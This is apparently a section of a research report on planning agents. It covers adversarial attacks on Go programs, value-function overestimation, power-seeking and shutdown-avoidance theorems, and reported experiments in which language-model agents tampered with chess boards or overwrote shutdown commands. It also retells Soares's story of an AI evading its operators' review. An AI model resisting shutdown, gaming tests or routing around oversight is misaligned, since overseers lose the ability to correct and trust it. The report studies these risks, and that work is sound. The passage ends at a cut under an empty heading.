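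### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Go is a good test of how much search can correct, because a Go program's world model is the exact rules. If the program loses from a winning position, the learned networks that propose moves and estimate values made errors that the search did not correct.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, and its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it.

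| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search reduces the weakness, but very slowly. KataGo is already much stronger than any person at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. A Go expert on the team also exploited the weakness without help from a computer, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server after learning the method from the attacker's games.

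KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to defend against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the original architecture caused the weakness. They were able to train new attackers that often beat each of the three defences.

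| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions (May 2024 network) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| The same attacker against more search | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring attack. People find these variations similar and equally easy to handle, but a defence that a program learned against one did not work against the next. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to protect a program against any fixed attack. They suspect that the shared weakness comes from training by self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that choose moves the same way it does.

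The third and fourth rows matter most for a planner. Eight times as much search nearly eliminated one attack, but others still worked at 65,536 visits. This is probably because search can correct a bad estimate only if it examines the moves that expose the error, and a proposer with the same error gives those moves little weight. A builder therefore can't assume that more search will fix the planner's remaining mistakes.

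These programs lost to opponents trained to find their mistakes, and the ring hardly ever comes up in ordinary play. The results show that an evaluator can be superhuman on average and still contain huge errors, but not that a planner's own search would find such errors with nobody steering it towards them.

### An accurate model with an inflated value function

Search can select for errors in a planner's learned value function even without an opponent. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, MR.Q was tested with a search that looks three steps ahead and uses the value function for everything beyond. The search lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of 17 simulated tasks, such as making a humanoid stand or a dog run. Its score on the standing humanoid fell by 757 points, on a scale with a maximum of 1,000. The same search improved TD-MPC2's score on 12 of the 17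 tasks, although TD-MPC2's world model was no more accurate than MR.Q's.

The cause was the value function. An agent learns from each step by moving its estimate towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), the reward it received plus the discounted estimated value of the action its *policy* π would take next. If the policy also chooses the agent's real actions, the agent soon tries an overrated action, and the disappointing result corrects the estimate. When a search chooses the real actions instead, the agent may never try the action its policy prefers. If that action is overrated, the error then goes uncorrected and inflates the other estimates that depend on it. The search then favours plans that end in states with inflated value estimates.

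Measurements at the end of training fit this account well. Adding search to MR.Q made its value function overestimate in nearly every task, and the only task that search improved was the one with the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 generally overestimated less, but its overestimates were high in the five tasks where search made it worse.

The proposed fix, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate, both in training and when scoring plans. The ten tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ elsewhere, so taking the minimum lowers the scores of plans that end in unfamiliar states.

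| Benchmark | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The Gym scores are relative to an older algorithm, and the others are points divided by 1,000. MRS.Q also includes a few smaller changes, but much of its improvement comes from taking the minimum of ten value functions. Using two value functions instead of ten lowered the score by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands. Averaging the ten when scoring plans, instead of taking the lowest, lowered it by 0.33 and 0.19 respectively. On the Control Suite, MRS.Q still did slightly worse than MR.Q without any search, and its lead on Gym is within the margin of error.

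*Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning* (2023) explains why averaging the estimates is a weaker remedy than taking the minimum. If each estimate is too high on average, so is their mean. But the minimum can be too low. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lowest of two estimates is on average 0.56 too low, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 too low. *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (2020) therefore treats the number of value functions as a way to adjust between overestimating and underestimating. An agent that underestimates too much rejects good plans merely because they are unfamiliar. As with disagreement between world models, adding more value functions doesn't help with an error that all of them share.

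### Is uncertainty a good measure of risk?

A builder can apply the same caution to the world model by training several models and penalising plans on which they disagree. MOPO, a method from 2020, does this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. It replaces each predicted reward r with r − λu, where u measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is always at least as large as the amount by which model errors inflate the score, the penalised score never exceeds what the agent will actually get.

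*Learning from World Feedback* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) reports a case in which this kind of penalty failed to make a planner safer. A simulated robot crosses a ten-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it detects with a laser scanner. At each step, the robot compares 50 sequences of ten actions by their predicted distance from the goal plus λ times a measure of risk. Wang kept the model and the planner fixed and changed only the measure of risk. Each result comes from 200 episodes.

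| Measure of risk | Collisions at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Network trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest predicted distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Uncertainty was only weakly correlated with danger (below 0.15). The models' predictions differed where data were sparse or the view was blocked, while collisions happened at the edges of obstacles, which may be predictable. Penalizing uncertainty pushed the robot towards predictable places, and in narrow corridors some of those were close to hazards.

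The study is small, with one author and one main environment. The rise from 26% to 34% is 16 episodes out of 200, which could partly be luck, but the gap between 34% and the other methods is too large to be luck. The comparison also favours the other methods in one respect, because with λ at zero the robot's score contains no penalty for hitting anything, and the three successful measures supplied that missing part of the goal. Uncertainty could not supply it, because a model can predict with no uncertainty that the robot will hit a wall.

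So the result is compatible with MOPO, which addresses a different problem. A planner needs both an uncertainty penalty, to protect against plans that look good because the model is wrong, and a harm cost, to protect against plans whose harm the model predicts correctly. *Learning from World Feedback* limits its claim to settings where the agent can't see everything and costs jump, and says that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly elsewhere. Its advice to check on recorded cases that a signal is high when harm follows, before using that signal as a measure of risk, is good in any setting.

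### Should an agent search for highly graded plans?

Each of these remedies tries to make the score harder to exploit. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that this is the wrong approach for very capable agents, and that builders should avoid designs in which one part searches for plans that another part will grade highly. He argued that such an agent looks for any plan that gets a high grade, and that the more plans it can consider, the more of those it finds will be plans the grader has overrated.

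He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version the boy cares about working hard, and in the other he cares about choosing plans that his mental model of his mother would rate highly. At first, both boys study. As the second gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives better ratings to plans involving the teacher, so he studies less and spends more time near the gym. Eventually he looks for an argument so persuasive that she would approve of anything. This differs from sensor tampering because the boy never has to tamper with his mother or her ratings. The grader can be a formula inside the agent, and errors in that formula are enough to cause the problem.

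Turner would like agents to plan more like a person who thinks of three plans and picks the one that feels best. That person uses a grade without making the grade the goal, and with so few plans the optimiser's curse is mild. An agent that cares about diamonds would try to avoid plans that merely fool its own judgement about diamonds, since those plans don't produce any. Turner gave about a 95% chance that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence.

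Critics accept that the danger is real but doubt that the alternative avoids it. Instilling better values can go wrong in the same way. If trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward an agent for producing them even once, the agent may come to value pictures and pursue them with all its ability. Considering only three plans doesn't by itself protect against this, because whatever generated those plans may already have selected them strongly for the wrong thing. The critics also point out that a grader only has to be right about the plans the agent can find. Turner answers that an agent with slightly wrong values may still behave well, whereas an agent that searches for high grades will seek out the grader's worst mistake.

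Turner's description is true of the planners in this report, since the joining code picks the plan with the highest score. How much this matters depends on quantities that a builder can partly measure. When errors are light-tailed, as in the first table, a wider search finds a plan that is overrated but still better than before. Turner's pessimism fits planners with heavy-tailed errors, a rich action set and a search large enough to reach the extremes. The Go results give his view some support, because Tseng and colleagues could always train a new attacker that beat the defended program, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the program. But a planner that examines 243 plans from a proposer trained on ordinary behaviour is far from searching all possible plans. A builder can also use a *quantilizer*, which chooses at random among the better plans instead of picking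 the very best one.

### Plotting predicted against achieved score

A builder can detect this kind of selection by running the same agent with different search budgets. The test needs a fixed set of starting situations, perhaps 200, and a simulator or a sealed-off copy of the real environment. For each situation, the builder runs the search with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 simulations, carries out each chosen plan, and records both the score the planner predicted and the score the plan achieved. Plotting both scores against the budget shows whether the extra search improves the results.

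If the predicted and achieved scores both rise with more search, the search is finding better plans, even if the gap between the scores widens, as it does with normally distributed errors. The builder should still lower the predicted scores before comparing them with any fixed threshold. If the predicted score keeps rising while the achieved score levels off, the additional search is mostly selecting for errors. If the achieved score starts to fall, as it does in the heavy-tailed example, the search budget should stay below the point where the decline begins.

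The test needs three precautions. The achieved score should come from an independent measure, such as a hand count of boxes, because an evaluator that scores a plan too high may also score its result too high. The agent should carry out the whole plan without replanning, or the builder should compare the prediction only with the part the agent followed. The builder should also plot the worst few results at each budget separately, because an average over 200 situations can hide one disaster.

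When a gap appears, the builder can find its source by comparing the predicted states with the real ones and then running the evaluator on the real ones. If the states differ, the search is exploiting the world model. If they match but the evaluator's score is far above the independent measure, the error is in the evaluator. Carrying out some random plans from the same search trees also helps. In the example of the 100 plans, the random plans' scores have no average error, while the winners' scores are 1.8 too high. A builder who tested only random plans would conclude that the scores were fine.

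## Which plans ordinary goals favour

A search can choose a harmful plan without making any mistake. Suppose the cart's world model predicts correctly, and its evaluator correctly counts only delivered boxes. A technician is on her way to switch the cart off for maintenance. If the cart can keep her out by pushing a pallet across the doorway, a plan that includes this step delivers more boxes and scores higher. Staying switched on is then an instrumental goal, although nobody put it in the evaluator.

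### Omohundro's chess robot

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost any goal leads to plans of this kind once a system is capable enough. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so actions that let someone switch it off score very low. Omohundro expected the robot to resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

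His list also includes improving its own software and protecting its goal from change. He calls these tendencies *drives*, but his argument assumes only that the system picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, not that it has a human-like psychology. He defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he wasn't claiming that they are unavoidable. But he thought it hopeless to use barriers to stop a capable system from improving itself, because the system would treat each barrier as another problem to solve.

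A modest goal may not remove the incentive. Suppose the cart has to deliver only three boxes, and its evaluator scores each plan by its chance of success. If the ordinary plan succeeds 98.5% of the time and blocking the doorway first raises this to 99.5%, the search selects the plan that blocks the doorway. *A list of core AI safety problems*, a forum post by the researcher Davidad, argues that in an uncertain world an agent can always raise its chance of success by gaining power, and suggests capping the score at a level such as 98%. Both plans would then score 98%, and the choice between them would depend on how the program breaks ties.

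### What Turner and colleagues proved

Omohundro's argument is informal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of it for Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states and actions and fixed probabilities for where each action leads.

Suppose an agent can either switch off and stay off, or continue to a junction where it can choose one of nine other states to stay in for good. The rewards of these ten final states are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the agent barely discounts the future, only the state where it ends up matters. Each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest reward, so switching off has a one in ten chance of being the best choice.

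The chance that switching off is best depends strongly on the discount γ. If all the rewards, including the junction's, are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that chance is 0.5 − 0.4γ.

| Discount γ | Roughly how many steps count | Chance that switching off is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10.4% |

Continuing keeps nine states open to this agent, and it can choose the best of them later. The agent has no special aversion to being off, since each of the other nine states is also best in only one case in ten. If one of the nine were chosen at random instead, switching off would be better half the time, even for an agent that barely discounts the future.

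Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's average ability to achieve goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V\* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get under R from state s, and E averages over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't affect it. The fraction in front converts the total to a per-step average. In the example, the off state has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw, and the junction has a power of 0.9, the average of the highest of nine draws.

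Their general result doesn't require random goals. Take any ten different rewards. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign them to the ten final states, and exactly one-tenth of these give the highest reward to the off state. The result on shutdown counts reassignments in the same way:

P(the best long-run behaviour is anything except staying in x) ≥_most P(it is staying in x)

Here x is any single state where the agent can stay forever, if it can also reach another such state. The probabilities are over a distribution of reward functions, and "best" means having the highest average reward over an unlimited future. The symbol ≥_most means that if one reassigns the rewards to the states in every possible way, the left side is larger at least as often as the right side. If there is a third state where the agent can stay, the reverse does not hold. An agent can never leave a shutdown state, so optimal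 policies tend to avoid entering it. In Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

The same result also predicts harmless behaviour, such as a robot tending not to stand forever in any particular spot in a room. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture that optimal agents will gather resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet understand when seeking power means taking it from someone else.

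### From the theorem to a planner somebody has built

The cart's builder wrote its evaluator and can read it, rather than drawing it at random, so a count of reward functions is weak evidence about what it favours. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. The count is harder to dismiss when the evaluator is learned, because training fixes its scores only on the examples it has seen.

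*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) begins with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar then consider all the goals that fit an agent's training, and put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

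If one of these goals makes shutting down the best choice, we can swap the reward of the off state with that of a new state that the agent can reach and keep revisiting. The agent then does better by staying on. The new goal fits the training equally well, because the swap affects no state from training. If n states allow such a swap, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which for nine states is again nine in ten.

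The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from those that fit. The random choice is probably the weakest assumption, since a neural network's scores for new states depend on their resemblance to familiar ones. The proof also requires a high γ, a shutdown state that never occurred in training, and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any familiar state. Finally, it requires that rewards are never negative, so staying on never lowers the agent's total reward. Many planners don't meet this last condition. The traveller's score, for example, was minus the minutes she spent. A planner that loses reward at every step may shut down too readily if it loses none while off.

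A builder can remove another of the conditions by including shutdowns in the evaluator's training examples. But if the builder also trains the world model on those examples, the model will get better at predicting shutdowns and what prevents them, so the search will find the plan with the pallet more easily.

Even if the evaluator favours staying on, a short horizon may prevent the search from choosing a plan that keeps the cart on. Suppose the cart delivers a box every five minutes and would need five minutes to block the doorway. The technician will arrive in ten minutes and keep the cart off for two hours.

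| Planning horizon | Boxes if the cart lets her in | Boxes if it blocks the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| 130 minutes | 2 | 25 |

With a ten-minute horizon, the cart lets her in. Davidad's post proposes using the same effect through a built-in shutdown timer, so that any attempt to gain power would have to produce its benefits within a short time. A value function can remove this protection, because it estimates what happens after the horizon. If it has learned that a running cart delivers another 24 boxes in the next two hours and a switched-off cart delivers none, blocking the doorway scores 25 and letting her in scores 2, even with a ten-minute horizon.

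The plans a search can find also depend on the actions available to the agent. If a cart can't move pallets, its search tree has no branch where it blocks the doorway with one. Even if it can, a proposer trained on ordinary deliveries may never suggest blocking the doorway. An agent with a web browser, like the one in Max H's sketch, has far more ways than a cart to get money or computing time, or to copy its own files.

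The theorem also concerns optimal policies, whereas real planners search only a small part of a very large tree. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to decision-making that is far from optimal, as long as it is *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it to different outcomes. A planner seems to fit this description well, because replacing its evaluator immediately changes which branch it chooses. But the search can be redirected only to plans it can find, so the horizon, the proposer and the action set still limit how far the result applies.

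### Useful to have or worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, since that would delay the delivery.

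Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices they would favour. In a single decision between two actions with different consequences, each is equally likely to be the better one. He finds only three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards surviving or acquiring resources.

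The example with ten outcomes shows the bias towards later choices that Gallow describes. It is also built to favour staying on, since the agent loses nothing by continuing and keeps nine outcomes open. In the warehouse, blocking the doorway means losing a delivery and might damage the pallet. A planner's search weighs these losses against the gains, so Gallow's objection doesn't rule out the plan with the pallet. But it does mean that nobody can tell by argument alone whether the planner will choose that plan.

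Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sees more merit in the idea of power. He treats an agent's power as the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one option allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the option extends the range in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it and will accept a small risk to get it. Survival is usually such an option, assuming for simplicity that a surviving agent could always do nothing and get the same results as if it were off.

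But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably do. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, which gives it a satisfactory result every time instead of 92% of the time. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%, so which option counts as more power depends on the agent's goal.

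Tarsney expects the argument to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. It may predict little about agents in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and many others can resist. He doesn't claim that real agents will have random or nearly random goals.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if many agents would pursue some power, it doesn't follow that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly finds that the usual argument that agents would preserve themselves needs substantial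 extra assumptions to support fears of a catastrophe.

For a planner, Thorstad's reply depends on what the evaluator scores. The technician's interests affect the cart's choice of plan only if the score includes them. Thorstad thinks capable systems will understand such considerations, and reports that GPT-4o refused, for sound moral reasons, when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This gives some reason to expect a language model to give an obviously monstrous plan a low score. It is weaker evidence about a search that compares thousands of plans, some of which may cause harm that the description of the predicted state doesn't mention.

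Philosophers also disagree about whether agents will protect their own goals. Gallow finds a bias toward doing so, but Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Whether a planner protects its goal depends partly on whether the program lets it foresee changes to that goal, as Everitt and colleagues showed with the rocks and diamonds.

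### LeCun on the drive to dominate

LeCun holds that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Turner and colleagues cite his 2019 article with Anthony Zador as an example of the view that fears of power-seeking AI come from thinking of AI systems as people. On this view, humans seek power because evolution favoured those who did, and machines did not evolve that way.

Joseph Carlsmith replies in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the argument starts from the premise that power is useful for pursuing objectives, not from human nature, and that this premise would hold even for a system with no evolutionary past. He takes a stronger version of the objection more seriously. No one was steering evolution towards creatures that don't seek power, and engineers who try to build systems that don't seek it may find this fairly easy.

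LeCun is right that a world model and a search contain no wish to dominate anyone. But his proposed planner still looks for the actions with the lowest cost, and if being shut down means failing at the task, plans that prevent shutdown will have a lower task cost. He has to rely on guardrails to rule out such plans, so the dispute is largely about whether builders can write the guardrails well enough.

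### Measurements in working agents

Experimenters have looked for this behaviour mainly in language-model agents. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes two tests. In one, agents played chess against Stockfish and occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when told they couldn't win by normal play. In the other, models received a request to shut themselves down while working through a series of maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when their instructions explicitly forbade it.

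The agents in these tests were language models that chose one step at a time, with no separate program to compare predicted outcomes. A trained habit of finishing tasks could produce the same behaviour without any calculation about survival. In the title of their 2026 paper, "Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs", Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish attribute the resistance to unfinished work. In July 2025 Rajamanoharan and Nanda suggested that ambiguous instructions, rather than self-preservation, might explain such results.

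Newer work makes the behaviour easier to measure. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures how inclined language-model agents are to pursue instrumental goals. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns recorded runs of AI agents into shutdown tests by inserting shutdown requests into them. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* concludes that the case for catastrophic resistance needs substantially more evidence than experiments have supplied so far.

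Comparable measurements on agents that search with a learned world model are hard to find, so the case that such planners will avoid shutdown still rests mostly on theory. A test on a planner would be easier to interpret, because the builder could announce a shutdown to the cart in a simulation, compare the scores of branches where it complies with those where it doesn't, and find the planning horizon at which blocking the doorway starts to score higher than complying.

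## Whether harmless parts can make a dangerous planner

A hypothetical household robot carries a tank of bleach and a tank of ammonia. Its maker has watched it mop with each separately, without harming anyone. The robot's world model predicts how the floor will look after any mopping and is nearly always right. Its evaluator scores the predicted floor from 0 to 1, and professional cleaners agree with the scores. The code that connects the model and the evaluator compares every plan of up to two moppings.

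| Plan | Score for the floor | Air in the kitchen, which the model doesn't track |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | Safe |
| Bleach | 0.6 | Safe |
| Ammonia | 0.6 | Safe |
| Bleach, then ammonia | 0.9 | Toxic |
| Ammonia, then bleach | 0.9 | Toxic |

The search picks a plan that uses both products. Bleach and ammonia react to give off chloramine gas, so the robot poisons the air even though every part passed its test. A shorter horizon wouldn't help, because a robot that looked only one step ahead would mop with bleach to reach 0.6, plan again, and mop with ammonia to reach 0.9.

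The maker's tests showed that no single action does harm in a clean kitchen, but the second mopping takes place in a kitchen with bleach on the floor. To cover sequences, the maker needs a set of states in which every permitted action is harmless and leads to a state in the same set. A robot that starts in such a set can't do harm with any sequence of permitted actions. Clean kitchens alone don't form such a set, because mopping leaves bleach or ammonia on the floor. If the maker forbids the robot to change tanks until it has rinsed the floor, kitchens that are clean, have only bleach on the floor or have only ammonia on the floor together form such a set.

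Someone has to know about the reaction to write that rule, and the number of tests needed to find it grows quickly with the length of the sequences tested. With 50 cleaning products, there are 50 single actions to test, 2,450 ordered pairs and 117,600 ordered triples of different products.

A person following a printed checklist that included both products would do the same damage, so the example shows that harmless actions can combine badly but shows little about planning. Search makes more difference when harmful combinations are rare. Fifty products make 1,225 pairs. If only one pair is toxic, a robot choosing pairs at random would pick it about once in 1,225 attempts, but a search that scores only how clean the floor is will choose it every time if that pair also cleans best.

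### When guarantees carry over to the whole

Engineers who prove that programs are correct use a method called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. For each part, they write down what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs, then check that the other parts always supply inputs that meet those assumptions. But in 1987 the computer security researcher Daryl McCullough showed that two systems that each kept secrets from ordinary users could leak them when connected. He also described a stricter security property that still holds when systems that have it are connected. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt argued in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that people can combine individually safe AI models to do harm.

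So safety sometimes carries over to the whole, and a builder can try to arrange this. It isn't enough for each part to be harmless alone, because that covers only the typical inputs its makers tested, and a search changes the inputs. Suppose an evaluator gives a wildly inflated score to one state in 10,000. A tester who tries 1,000 random states has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. A search that compares 10,000 independent states has a 63% chance of meeting at least one such state, and will probably choose it, because the joining code acts on the state with the highest score.

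### Max H's argument from combination

The cleaning robot did harm because its model left out the air. Max H's argument is more worrying because it applies even when every part works well. It is about a *steering system*, Max H's term for a system that takes a set of actions and a description of desired outcomes and steers towards those outcomes better than a smart person could with the same actions.

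The argument starts from the claim that a system can steer towards a goal even if none of its parts do. Max H's evidence was the language-model agents of early 2023. Training GPT-4 had taken hundreds of engineers, but a single developer could write a script that linked calls to it into an agent. Max H concluded that most of the agency comes from the code that joins the models, even though most of the effort goes into the models themselves. That seems right for those agents, but it isn't true in general. Hamrick and colleagues found that a typical MuZero agent kept about nine-tenths of its ability with its search switched off.

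The system also needs actions that reach beyond the computer, and Max H thinks a web browser provides them. A person alone in a room with an internet connection can take a remote programming job and use the wages to hire people to build a house. A program that used the browser as skillfully as that person could do the same. Max H expects builders to supply as many actions as the system can use, and companies have since treated web agents roughly this way.

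The next claim is that a change to one part can suddenly make the whole much more capable. Someone might install a better world model or proposer, or give the agent more time and resources. They might also give it a bad evaluator, by accident or out of curiosity, believing they can always switch the agent off.

Making the world model more accurate can abruptly make a planner dangerous, even if nothing else changes. Suppose an agent can choose between a harmless two-step plan worth 40 points and a harmful ten-step plan worth 100. A plan earns nothing if any of its predictions is wrong, so the planner multiplies each plan's points by the chance that all its predictions are right. If the model predicts each step correctly 80% of the time and errors are independent, the ten-step prediction is fully correct 11% of the time. The planner then chooses the harmless plan, which scores 26 points against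 11. Raising the accuracy per step to 97% increases that 11% chance to 74%, and the planner chooses the harmful plan, which now scores 74 points against 38.

| Accuracy per step | Harmless plan | Harmful plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25.6 | 10.7 | Harmless |
| 89% | 31.7 | 31.2 | Harmless |
| 90% | 32.4 | 34.9 | Harmful |
| 97% | 37.6 | 73.7 | Harmful |

The model improves smoothly, but the agent's behaviour changes completely between 89% and 90%. Every test of the model alone would show an improvement. The evaluator hasn't changed either, and it has always scored the harmful outcome higher.

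Many planners don't discount for their model's unreliability. Such a planner would choose the harmful plan at every accuracy in the table. Before the upgrade, 89% of its attempts would go wrong at some step, and its operators might well notice. After the upgrade, most attempts would succeed. An agent with a weak model may therefore have a good safety record only because its mistakes prevented the harm.

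Max H then argues that somebody will make such a change, because joining parts is much easier than training them. Even if companies keep their best models private, one researcher at a lab could assemble the agent as an experiment. Alignment research may not prevent this, since a method that makes it easier to specify a good evaluator would also help someone specify a bad one.

The final premise is that the search can reach catastrophic plans, which might involve engineered organisms, computer viruses or deception. Max H thinks such plans lie "not too deep in the tree", and that the laws of physics let a system rearrange the world far more freely than the rules of chess let a player rearrange a board. If all the premises are true, the agent could become dangerous without any part acquiring a hidden goal or learning to deceive.

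### Useful habits that combine into deception

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes a similar argument about habits of thought within one system, rather than separate programs like Max H's. He is answering people who hope that developers can simply train an AI not to deceive anyone.

He tells a story about an AI that is designing a microbe with a diamond-like shell. People in a laboratory carry out its experiments. Training has given it internal detectors that stop any thought leading towards deception. The AI notices that the laboratory takes longer to start work when the instructions are longer. This is because operators read the instructions first. They often reject long ones, but the developers have kept the rejections out of the AI's memory so that it won't learn to resist interruption. From the delays it does remember, the AI estimates a chance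 of more than 1% that its next batch will stall the laboratory for 200 years.

The AI investigates, but its thoughts keep stopping whenever they get close to the operators. It then translates the problem into an abstract form and solves it there, a method that has worked for many other problems. It draws a graph in which each node stands for an operator and the weights show how carefully each one tends to check. A brute-force search of the graph finds that the AI should first send a dozen or so small requests, then send the long one on a particular weekday. The detectors have never worked on graphs, and extending them to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

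In Soares's view, each habit in the story is useful and none is deceptive on its own. The AI ends up evading its operators because doing so does in fact serve its goal, and general problem-solving is good at finding such facts. An AI could be trained to avoid obviously deceptive thoughts with little loss of ability, but training it not to combine its skills in new ways would severely limit what it can do.

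The last step of the story is an ordinary search over a graph, so the lesson applies directly to a planning agent. A filter that removes every deceptive-looking suggestion from the proposer's shortlist would let through "send a small request" and "wait until Thursday". The sequence evades review only because of how the operators behave, which a filter on single actions doesn't check.

Soares calls the story fanciful and says a real system would have a different weakness. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the AI would need anything as exotic as a graph when more mundane ways around the detectors should be easier to find. Soares thought the question was fair and left it open. The story illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how often such combinations arise in practice.

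Soares sees at least two ways to avoid this problem. Developers could build an AI whose goals would not be served by deception, so that it could consider the idea freely and correctly reject it. Or they could make sure that the AI never combines its habits in a way that reveals the benefits of deception. He thinks this second option would require a far deeper understanding of the AI's thinking than anyone has.

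Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that the story's AI was bound to fail because it applies its intelligence to only one of its two aims. It plans cleverly for the microbe, while its honesty is just a set of reflexes. If it wanted honesty roughly as much as it wanted the microbe, it would look for ways its plans might mislead someone and be glad to find and remove them.

Another commenter expected the AI to treat its reflexes as obstacles, because "avoid deception" is a vague prohibition on many kinds of behaviour, while "build the microbe" is a definite target. Byrnes agreed that one desire might override the other but said this wasn't inevitable. An agent whose score is log A + log B, where A is progress on one aim and B is progress on the other, will usually divide its effort between them. For example, a plan with A = 4 and B = 0.9 scores higher than one with A = 10 and B = 0.1, because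 the score rises with A × B, which is 3.6 for the first plan and 1 for the second.

For a planner, Byrnes's suggestion means putting honesty into the evaluator, so that the search looks for honest plans instead of plans that get past a filter. This is better than the filter alone, but the evaluator has to measure honesty well even on the plans that the search selects. Byrnes had no reliable method for training an AI to want honesty, and called punishing it for deception "a really crap plan", partly because the punishment also teaches it not to get caught.

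### Whether the danger is in the plan or the planner

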